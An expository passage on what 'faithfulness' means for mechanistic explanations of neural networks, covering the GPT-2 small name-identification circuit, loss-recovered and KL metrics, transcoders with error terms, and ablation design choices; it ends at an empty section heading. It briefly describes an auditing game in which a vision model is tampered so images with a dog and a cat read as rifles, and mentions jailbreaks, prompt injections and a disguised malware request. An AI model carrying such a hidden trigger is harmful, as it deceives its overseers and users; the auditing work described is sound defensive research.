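# Faithfulness in mechanistic explanations of neural networks: what the word means and why it is hard to pin down

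## What a mechanistic explanation is and what faithfulness asks of it

A mechanistic explanation describes how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the network. Most researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that produces these explanations, want them to be faithful, but they disagree on what has to match. Some require only that the explanation give the same outputs as the network, while others also require the same intermediate steps.

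The field exists because nobody writes those steps down. Developers design a training process, which sets the numbers inside the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and then test it. Questions of faithfulness come up at the testing stage.

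The meaning of "mechanistic" has drifted, and Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four uses, the loosest of which covers all research on interpreting AI models. In the narrowest technical use, an explanation has to identify causes inside the network, so a correlation between an internal number and a property of the text is not enough. This is the use that matters for faithfulness, because an experiment can contradict a causal claim. However, this definition doesn't specify how fine-grained the explanation should be. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biological mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms, such as ion channels inside neurons, and that no single level is the correct one. The same network may have one mechanistic explanation in terms of single multiplications and another in terms of much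 larger parts.

### Inside a language model

Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, usually continues with "Mary", as a person would. Researchers call this task indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how the model does it, and this explanation is one of the best known in the field.

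The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which move information from one position in the sentence to another. For example, a head at the final "to" can copy in information from the position of "Mary". Each layer also has an MLP, a block that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs take their input from the residual stream, a running vector at each position, and add their results back into it.

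The weights are the numbers that determine what each part of the network does. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every sentence. The activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a sentence, so they change when "Mary" becomes "Alice".

At the end, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. A token with logit *z* has probability *e* to the power *z*, divided by the sum of *e* to the power of each token's logit. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding 5 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. A tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of research, runs GPT-2 small on a nearly identical sentence, with "a bottle of milk" in place of the drink. "Mary" gets the highest logit, 18.09, and a probability of 70.07%.

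Across 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues found an average gap of 3.56 between the logits of the right name and the wrong one, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scored GPT-2 small on whether it completed each prompt correctly and got 79.7%. How good the model is at the task therefore depends on the measure, even before anyone tries to explain how the model does it.

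To compare two whole sets of probabilities, researchers often use the KL divergence. This is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all tokens, where *p* is a token's probability under the network and *q* is its probability under the substitute. The divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they differ more. If the network gives "Mary" 70% and a substitute gives it 60%, the divergence is about 0.02 nats when all other tokens are grouped together.

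Researchers usually find out what a part of a network does by ablating it, which means replacing its activation to remove the information it carries. The crudest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the activation's usual average. They instead used the activation's average over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". This average keeps what the sentences have in common, for instance that a name belongs in a certain place, but removes information about which name it was and whether it had appeared before. Other researchers use the activation from a single different sentence.

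A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, performs a particular task. To run the circuit by itself, they ablate everything outside it and look at the network's output.

A feature is a direction or unit inside the network that researchers treat as representing one recognisable thing, such as "this name has occurred before". Single neurons often make poor features because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Williams and colleagues warn that researchers also use "feature" to mean the thing in the text, which in this example is the repeated name itself. A mechanistic explanation needs the internal sense, since only something inside the network can cause its output.

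One candidate explanation for the John and Mary sentence is that the network lists the names, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. This recipe becomes a mechanistic explanation once somebody matches each step to parts of the network, as Wang and colleagues did with a circuit of 26 attention heads.

### Faithful and convincing

The three-step recipe is persuasive because it is short, gives the right answer, and resembles what a programmer might write, but none of this is evidence of how GPT-2 small works. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper mentions systems in which a second component, trained on human-written explanations, generates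 a text to justify each decision. The component learns to produce convincing text, but nothing guarantees that the text has any connection with how the model reached the decision.

Their worry was practical. Suppose a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and a judge takes the accompanying explanation to be the real basis for the prediction. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may then be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

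They therefore argued that people's opinion of an explanation does not show whether it is faithful. Anyone who could judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They were just as wary of testing whether explanations help people perform better. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the highlighted punctuation would make them doubt the wrong answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with what the model relied on. This contrived example shows that an explanation can be useful for reasons unrelated to its faithfulness. Mechanistic researchers can avoid at least the first problem by intervening on the network instead of asking for people's opinions.

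Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Researchers kept producing counterexamples to show that particular methods were unfaithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to go on indefinitely. They argued that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They called strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and proposed judging faithfulness by degree, which might differ between tasks or between regions of the input space. For example, an account of how GPT-2 small picks a name could be good for sentences about two people but poor for sentences about three. Their argument isn't strictly valid, because an explanation can lose information only about parts of a network that never affect anything. But an explanation of a language model that is short enough to read will almost certainly leave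 out parts that do.

Researchers also apply the word "faithful" to the reasoning that a language model writes out with its answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), for example, tests whether this reasoning helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Whether a mechanistic explanation is faithful is a different question, because somebody builds that explanation from the model's weights and activations, while the written reasoning is part of the model's output.

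### The network as its own explanation

A complete record of GPT-2 small's computation is a perfectly faithful description of it on any reading of the word. For the John and Mary sentence, the record would list every weight and every multiplication and addition up to the logit for "Mary". *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls such a record the straightforward explanation and notes that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output on this input. The paper grades it against a list of virtues from the philosophy of science. It does well on accuracy, precision and consistency, and it is open to refutation, but it fails on simplicity, since it compresses nothing, and it yields no new predictions. Their companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), observes that researchers know everything about the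 network at the level of its arithmetic and still do not understand it.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, used the same fact to argue against explaining black-box models at all. A completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. So a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. She recommended building models that people can read instead. That is little help to someone who has to work with an existing large language model and must accept some error to get a readable explanation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes the same trade-off, in which each gain in faithfulness brings the explanation closer to a copy of the model and makes it harder to understand.

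Faithfulness is therefore not a useful target by itself. Let *D*(*M*, *E*) be the mismatch between a network *M* and an explanation *E*, on any chosen measure. Minimizing *D* has a trivial solution, *E* = *M*, which gives a mismatch of zero. The problem only becomes interesting when size also counts. One can then minimize *D* among explanations no larger than *k*, or look for the smallest explanation whose mismatch stays below some bound. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) make this point about circuits in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, noting that the entire network is "trivially optimal" if size does not count.

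Recent papers account for circuit size in different ways. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size. *MechRL* (2026), which trains software agents to search for circuits, compares circuits of equal faithfulness and prefers the smaller one. Without a rule of this kind, a high faithfulness score means little, because a circuit that kept 140 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads could score very well and explain almost nothing.

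The size of an explanation is hard to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list several measures, including the number of things it mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that would generate it. Counting things is easy, but it gives a head with an intricate job the same weight as a head with a trivial one. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues that complexity is harder to pin down than faithfulness because it depends on the interpreter's frame of reference. It divides complexity into that of describing how the parts fit together and that of interpreting what each part does. The recipe for John and Mary takes three lines of English, but "drop any name that occurs twice" summarizes a lot of arithmetic spread over several heads, and a reader who wants to know how that arithmetic works will need many more lines.

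### Four things to specify

Even for an explanation of a fixed size, the claim "this explanation is faithful" is incomplete without a description of how faithfulness was tested. Miller and colleagues varied how they tested published circuits, including the one for the John and Mary task. They found that seemingly minor changes moved the scores a great deal, and concluded that a score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

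Similarly, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that two common tests of explanations that pick out important parts of the input can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the selected words and checks that the prediction holds. The other deletes those words and checks that the prediction weakens. They view faithfulness as a single, incompletely specified relation that each test completes differently, and they do not conclude that either test is mistaken.

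Their analysis does not cover circuits, but a mechanistic explanation leaves similar gaps to fill. Suppose that the explanation *E* is in a form one can run, like the network *M*. A definition of faithfulness then looks roughly like this:

*d*(*M*ᵢ(*x*), *E*ᵢ(*x*)) ≤ *ε*, for inputs *x* from a set *X* and interventions *i* from a set *I*.

It is complete only when somebody has said what *d*, *X*, *I* and *ε* are.

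The measure *d* determines what is compared. Suppose the network gives "Mary" 70% and "John" 2%, and the explanation gives them 35% and 1%. Both make "Mary" 35 times as probable as "John", so the gap between the two logits matches perfectly, even though the KL divergence shows a poor match, at about 0.27 nats even with all other words grouped together. A stricter definition would compare activations inside the network as well.

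Whether an explanation counts as faithful also depends on the inputs used to test it. The rule "output the second name in the sentence" correctly gives "Mary" for the example and works for every sentence with the names in that order. On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it wrongly gives "John". Wang and colleagues used both orders, so their sentences would expose the rule, but a set with only the first order would not. Researchers must also decide whether the explanation has to do well on average over the set or on every input in it.

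Interventions matter because two systems can behave the same when left alone but differently when someone intervenes on them. A definition of faithfulness may require no interventions, ablation of everything outside a circuit, or the same change to corresponding parts of the network and the explanation. The method of ablation also matters. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, faithfulness scores sometimes misranked circuits of equal size, judged by how the circuits behaved on held-out inputs. For one pool of circuits, the rate of such errors was 24.4% when the replacement activations came from other inputs and 46.2% when they were average activations.

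The tolerance *ε* is how much mismatch one will accept. Zero needs no further justification, but it may be unattainable, for example because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Any other value has to be justified by what the explanation is for. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted criteria for when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice, but left open what those criteria should be.

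Researchers complete the definition in different ways. Some want an explanation that could replace the whole network without changing its outputs, while others want a circuit that performs a single task. Some require the explanation to respond to interventions as the network does, and others require it to use the same mechanism as the network, even when the outputs match. Still others judge an explanation by what one can derive from it or do with it. Whichever definition they use, researchers also disagree about how close the match must be and which inputs it must cover. They disagree, for example, about whether to include jailbreaks, which get a model to do what it was trained to refuse, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in the material it is processing.

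## Faithful as a drop-in replacement for the whole network

The most demanding way to match a network's outputs is to build a readable network that could replace it. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, hoped for something close to this. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, compares the idea to running a compiler backwards, because Olah wanted to turn a trained network into code that people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network. Olah thought this possible because networks seemed to him to learn meaningful features, which researchers could find if they were willing to inspect every neuron. He contrasted this approach with most other interpretability research, which tried to approximate what a network does in particular cases.

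Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI risk, asked in the comments under Hubinger's post whether "faithful" meant that the code had to give identical outputs for every input or only capture the important elements. He thought an exact match could not work, because neural networks are continuous and code like the Linux kernel is discrete, and he was not sure how a looser match would work.

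Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, replied that faithfulness lies on a spectrum. Exact identity is nearly impossible because computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic. His team wanted "effectively identical IO" (input and output), which he defined for working purposes as an interpretable network that could serve as a drop-in replacement for the original with no impact on final accuracy. Researchers could round the weights and remove any that had no effect on accuracy, but the team did not want interpretable approximations of the network. As for discreteness, Goh expected the code to be numerical, and he noted that people already understand numerical algorithms such as SIFT, which finds distinctive points in images. He had discussed the reply with Olah but did not claim to speak for him.

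Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs". A readable replacement that always gave the same answers as the original network would be valuable because it would bring us much closer to that ability.

### Same accuracy, different answers

Goh's definition compares how often two networks are right, so two networks can match by this measure and still give different answers. Suppose an image classifier and its replacement each get 900 of 1,000 images right. They may fail on the same 100 images, but if the replacement instead fails on 100 images the original got right, the networks disagree about 200 images. Two networks with the same accuracy *a* can disagree on a fraction of inputs as large as 2(1 − *a*), as long as *a* is at least one half. At 70% accuracy, they could disagree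 on 60% of inputs. Below 50%, they could disagree on every input.

The accuracy test therefore allows the approximations that Goh wanted to keep out. A small, readable model trained to imitate the network would pass if its new mistakes happened to balance the ones it corrected. Goh's description of how to make the replacement excludes such a model, because it starts from the original weights and allows only rounding them and removing idle ones. But rounding is also an approximation, and coarse enough rounding will change individual answers, possibly before it changes the accuracy. The definition does not specify how coarse the rounding can be.

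This matters for the use Olah considered most important, catching problems before a network is deployed. His team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher tampers with a network, for example so that it classifies images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another has to work out the change from the network's internals. Suppose that one test image in a thousand contains both animals. A readable replacement without the flaw would differ from the network in accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to dismiss as no impact. An auditor who studied the replacement would find nothing wrong. Comparing the two networks' answers image by image would be a better test, but only if the test set included such images.

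### Hand-written curve detectors

Goh mentioned that the team was already trying to reverse engineer a fairly sophisticated vision model, and much of what they went on to publish was about InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in one of the model's early layers that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. It gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Some rely on the images that activate a neuron. For example, rotating an image makes one neuron stop responding and its neighbour start. The last argument involves building a replacement on a small scale. The researchers worked out how the network constructs its curve detectors, then set all the weights of a substitute by hand, and the substitute behaved much like the original.

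*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the construction, in which simple edge filters feed into detectors for lines and rough curves, and these feed into the full curve detectors. The weights follow the same pattern at every orientation, only rotated, so there is much less to understand. A short Python program could fill in the substitute's roughly 50,000 weights. On synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations, the hand-written neurons approximated the natural ones.

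The experiment is good evidence of understanding because the weights came from the researchers' account of the algorithm. If they had trained the substitute to copy the original neurons, it might have matched them without anyone knowing why. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness in Goh's sense. A match on synthetic curves does not establish that InceptionV1 would classify photographs equally well with the hand-written neurons in place. Those neurons were an interpretable approximation of one small part of the network, and they handled colours and textures less well than the originals did.

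Writing weights by hand is also very slow. In a later comment reviewing the research programme on Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, said he did not expect manual inspection of all the weights and neurons to scale. Large language models have billions of weights, and researchers who want to replace parts of them usually train the replacement.

### Loss recovered

One kind of trained replacement is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that takes an activation vector and rebuilds it as a combination of features. It has many features, but training penalizes it for using more than a few at a time. The aim is to find features that are easier to interpret than neurons, which can have several meanings. Olah and colleagues, for example, found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to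 another with five meanings, a researcher has in effect 25 connections to untangle.

The rebuilt vector is never quite the same as the original. To find out how much the difference matters, researchers insert the rebuilt vector into the language model in place of the original, let the remaining layers run, and measure the loss. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over a body of text, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They also measure the loss of the unmodified model and the loss when they replace the vector with zeros. The score is then

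loss recovered = (*L*_zero − *L*_replaced) / (*L*_zero − *L*_original).

A replacement no better than zeros scores 0%, and one with the same loss as the original scores 100%. For example, if the loss is 10.0 with zeros, 3.2 with the replacement and 3.0 with the original, the score is 6.8/7.0, or about 97%.

The remaining gap of 0.2 nats can still be large, even though the result looks near-perfect. The gap is an average per token, and since *e* to the power −0.2 is 0.82, the correct token typically gets a probability 18% lower than before. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the probability of the whole passage falls by a factor of *e* to the power 20, or about 485 million. The gap can also be expressed as training computation. If a developer has to use ten times as much computation to lower a model's loss by 11%, getting from 3.2 down to 3.0 would take about 3.6 times as much. Inserting the replacement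 would then have made the model as weak as one trained with less than a third of the computation.

The percentage is high mainly because zeros are such a poor replacement. If researchers used the average activation as the baseline instead, the same replacement would score 90% with a baseline loss of 5.0, but only 50% with a baseline loss of 3.4. Scores for different layers are hard to compare for the same reason. If a network depends heavily on one layer and little on another, a rough replacement for the first can score higher than a careful replacement for the second.

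Loss recovered has the same weakness as accuracy, since it measures how well each model predicts the text without comparing their predictions with each other. Suppose the original gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 at one point and 0.2 at another, while the modified model gives 0.2 and then 0.8. The average loss is 0.92 for both, so the score is 100%, even though their predictions were quite different at both points. The KL divergence would show the difference.

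A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation but does not explain how the network computed it. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP's output from its input and can therefore replace the MLP's computation. They trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders on a layer of GPT-2 small, varying the penalty for using many features. A stronger penalty generally makes the result easier to interpret but less faithful to the layer, so no single transcoder's loss can show how much faithfulness is given up for interpretability.

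### Replacing every MLP at once

When researchers replace one layer, the rest of the original network is still there to do most of the work. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, attempted something closer to Olah's goal. Working at Anthropic, they replaced all the MLPs in a language model with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Let *x*ₗ be the residual stream at layer *l*, and let *E* and *D* stand for weights that the transcoder learns. The feature activations *a*ₗ and the rebuilt MLP output *ŷ*ₗ are

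*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*E*ₗ *x*ₗ)

*ŷ*ₗ = *D*₁,ₗ *a*₁ + *D*₂,ₗ *a*₂ + … + *D*ₗ,ₗ *a*ₗ

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between *ŷ*ₗ and the true MLP output *y*ₗ, added up over the layers, and penalizes the use of many features.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. An average of 88 were active at each token, and the reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, the largest had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active and an error of 21.7%. These errors compound when transcoders replace all the MLPs, because each layer receives an input that earlier layers have distorted, and the transcoders were trained only on undistorted inputs.

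Ameisen and colleagues then measured how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's. For the 18-layer model, they matched 50% of the time. To avoid tokens that were too easy, the test used only prompts on which the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. Since the original is right on all of these prompts, the replacement is right on about half of them. The match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, which includes the easy tokens.

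This is not a drop-in replacement by Goh's standard. The match rate is still far better than guessing among thousands of tokens, and it rose as the researchers added features. It was also higher than the rate for ordinary transcoders, each confined to one layer. However, matching the top token is a fairly weak requirement, since the two models can agree on that token while giving very different probabilities to it and to all the others.

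The replacement model also keeps the original's attention heads, which leaves a gap in the explanation even when the outputs match. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt" and copying it. Ameisen and colleagues draw attribution graphs, which show how the features active on a prompt influence each other and the output. Their graph for this prompt connects the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain why an attention head attended to it. Their graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended has the same problem. It traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks text following "(b)" but does not show how the model selected 1945 as the correct year.

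A replacement for the whole network has the same weights for every prompt, so researchers could in principle read them once and learn how the model handles any prompt. This worked fairly well for addition. Ameisen and colleagues looked at the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku's replacement uses on 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and could interpret most of the connections between those features. For instance, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 feeds into features for answers ending in 5.

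Outside such narrow tasks, they mostly found the connections hard to understand. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost any two have some connection weight between them, even if they are never active together and the weight never has an effect. Researchers can filter out these weights by checking which features are active on the same text. But the filter may also remove a connection through which one feature consistently keeps another inactive, which is part of how the model works.

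### Error terms

Because the full replacement model so often gives a different answer, Ameisen and colleagues base their attribution graphs on a corrected version, which they build separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder missed:

*e*ₗ = *y*ₗ − *ŷ*ₗ.

They then add *e*ₗ back as a constant, so that each layer outputs *ŷ*ₗ + *e*ₗ, which equals *y*ₗ. They also fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values in the original model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes this local replacement model, which preserves the original MLP outputs, from the full one, which uses only the transcoder's reconstructions. The local model gives the same outputs as the original on the chosen prompt by construction.

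The match is therefore no evidence that the transcoder is any good. A transcoder that returned zero for every input would produce the same match, since *e*ₗ would equal *y*ₗ and the error terms would supply the whole output. Such a transcoder would explain none of the computation in the MLPs.

The correction is also specific to its prompt. Suppose one entry of an MLP's output is 5.0 and the transcoder gives 4.4, so the error term is 0.6. On another prompt, the true value might be 3.0 and the transcoder's value 2.1. Adding the old error term would then give 2.7 instead of 3.0. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but departs from it further away.

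In an attribution graph, the error terms appear as nodes that influence other nodes but have no inputs. The researchers call what these nodes represent "dark matter". Tracing the influences on the output back to where they start gives an estimate of how much there is. In a graph for "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence started at the words of the prompt and 39% at error nodes. With transcoders confined to one layer each, only 37% started at the words. A more lenient score, which measures how much of the important nodes' direct input comes from something other than errors, was about 80% for both. These figures are for a single easy prompt. On a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes at the words of the request were error nodes.

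People usually study a smaller graph than the one these scores describe. A full graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes that contribute least to the output and count the removed nodes as error. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 on the lenient measure. Their default settings produced a graph with 55 nodes, which scored 0.70, and cutting it to 27 nodes reduced the score to 0.58. The local model's outputs match the original's exactly in every case, because the match does not depend on how much of the computation the features explain.

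The researchers test the features themselves by changing them and checking whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. These tests would still be needed if reconstruction improved, because a cross-layer transcoder can match a model's behaviour while hiding the actual computation. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates this in a toy model.

Other groups have since taken up the method. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. With the open-source tool *circuit-tracer*, anyone who has a suitable model and transcoders can produce attribution graphs that include error nodes. Each graph explains only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues still regard a set of interpretable parts and connections that holds for every input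 as the "North Star" of circuit research, and acknowledge that their graphs fall short of it.

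## Faithful as a circuit that performs a task alone

The claim that a circuit performs one task is much narrower than the claim that a replacement can stand in for a whole network. The circuit claim requires showing that a certain subset of the network's parts is enough for the task, but not explaining anything else the network does. A replacement for the whole network has to handle any text, and Ameisen and colleagues' replacement often failed to match even the most likely next token.

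A claim about a single task is easier to test, because researchers can generate thousands of sentences, know the right answer to each, and run experiments on individual attention heads. Wang and colleagues compare this to biologists' use of model organisms, where close study of one species leads to discoveries that hold for others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) consider it prohibitively expensive to understand one of the most capable models across all its training data. They suggest instead studying a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal, and using the results in a safety case, an argument that a system is safe to use.

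### Twenty-six attention heads

The circuit for the John and Mary sentence is still the standard example. To find it, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. They replaced what one head sends along a chosen path with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" shrank a lot, they counted the path as important.

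Three heads in the last few layers did the most to raise the score of "Mary" directly. Wang and colleagues call them Name Mover Heads because they attend to a name and copy it to the output. To check the copying, the researchers calculated the output each head would produce if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

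The researchers then looked for what steers the Name Movers towards "Mary" and found four S-Inhibition Heads, named after the subject of the sentence, "John". These heads attend to the second "John" and reduce the Name Movers' attention to the first. They pass on both the name and the position to avoid, and the position matters more.

The position comes from earlier heads. Duplicate Token Heads attend from the second "John" back to the first. Induction Heads, which rely on Previous Token Heads, get the same information by attending to the word after the first "John". Giving the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads activations with altered position information reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as altering the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Changing the names but keeping their positions had less than 8% of that effect.

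These five classes of heads carry out the three-step recipe, and the remaining two are not part of it. Two Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the name they attend to, which Wang and colleagues think may protect the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The researchers discovered the other class, eight Backup Name Mover Heads, by ablating all three Name Movers at once. They expected this to ruin performance, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. The researchers suspect that the backups result from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

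Most of the circuit's 26 heads matter at only one place in the sentence, so the circuit contains 1.1% of the possible combinations of head and position. But the heads depend on MLPs whose role nobody had explained. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every MLP running. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little damage, but ablating all of them together made the model unable to do the task.

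### Faithful, complete and minimal

Let *F*(*M*) be the whole network's average logit difference, and let *F*(*C*) be the average when everything outside the circuit *C* is ablated. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a good circuit:

- Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- Completeness: for every subset *K* of the circuit, |*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)| is small, where ∖ means "with these heads ablated".
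- Minimality: for every head *v* in the circuit, there is some set *K* of other heads in it such that |*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)| is large.

The circuit falls short of the network's 3.56 by 0.46, so it retains about 87% of the logit difference.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a network contains two identical mechanisms and gives the right answer when either one works, a circuit with only one of them would match the network perfectly but leave out half of what it does. Ablating that mechanism in both the circuit and the network exposes the omission, because the circuit fails while the network still succeeds. Minimality, by contrast, is meant to keep unnecessary heads out. The set *K* is needed because a head with a backup may seem useless until the backup is removed.

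A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test completeness on only a sample of them. The circuit did well when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but badly when they searched for the most damaging subset one head at a time. The worst gap between circuit and network was 3.09, nearly as large as the network's full logit difference. The subsets they found through this search mostly mixed heads from different classes, and they could not interpret them. Every head passed the minimality test, but some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

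For comparison, they built a naive circuit without the Negative and Backup Name Movers. It came within 0.1 of the network's logit difference, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. Removing random subsets of heads or whole classes of heads showed that the naive circuit was less complete, because the network could compensate with heads that the naive circuit lacked. But both circuits did about equally badly under the one-head-at-a-time search. The case for the larger circuit therefore rests on the milder tests of completeness and on separate experiments that identified what each class of heads does.

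Wang and colleagues list several other gaps. They did not know what produces the S-Inhibition Heads' attention patterns, and they skipped some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time. They also did not work out how the network uses the Induction Heads' output as a pointer to a position, a different role from the one researchers had previously found for such heads.

### Six choices in an ablation experiment

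The 87% figure comes from one way of isolating the circuit. Miller and colleagues describe an ablation experiment as a combination of six choices, and found that seven earlier studies each used a different combination. One choice is whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node, which is a part of the network such as an attention head, changes what every later part receives from it. Ablating an edge, which is the connection between two parts, changes only what one of them receives from the other.

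| Choice | Options | Effect on the John and Mary circuit's score |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads, neurons or features | Not varied |
| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Higher with edges than with nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or the activation from another sentence | Lower with another sentence than with an average |
| Token positions | Every position, or only those the circuit does not use | Lower with every position |
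| Direction | Remove information from a normal run, or restore it in a run on an altered sentence | Not varied |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Not varied |

The last two choices together determine what a good result looks like. If researchers run the normal sentence, performance should survive when they ablate everything outside the circuit and collapse when they ablate the circuit itself. If they run an altered sentence and put back normal activations, performance should recover when they restore the circuit's activations but not when they restore all the others. Restoring the circuit is a looser test than ablating the rest, because the restored information can also reach the output through connections outside the circuit.

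Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, so the heads in the circuit could still communicate through connections that the description left out. Miller and colleagues ran the test that best fits the original hypothesis, ablating the edges outside the circuit at the positions the circuit specifies. The median score was well over 100%, which is a failure to match the network because the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the network does.

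The score also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to calculate the average activations, possibly because an average over a few sentences still favours the particular names in them. The order of the two names affected the score too.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems with two other circuits. One, in a small model with four layers and no MLPs, predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. Its discoverers specified which token positions it uses, but when they tested it, they ablated at all positions. When the ablation took the specified positions into account, the score fell a lot, which suggests that the circuit relies on computation at positions its description leaves out.

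The other circuit, in the larger model Pythia 2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. It did much worse, with 0% accuracy, when the replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport than when they were averages. The researchers who found it were only trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this result does not refute them. But anyone who took the circuit to be a full account of the task would reach opposite conclusions from the two tests.

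### Averaging the scores

After the experiment, researchers still have to choose how to combine the results from different sentences. Suppose the whole network has a logit difference of 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence instead gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

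Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages instead and got substantially higher scores. Neither method is clearly better. Dividing the averages lets errors in opposite directions cancel, as in the example, where the circuit is off by 1 on both sentences and still scores 100%. Averaging the percentages gives too much weight to sentences on which the network barely distinguishes the two names. If the network's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that sentence scores 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

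### The empty circuit

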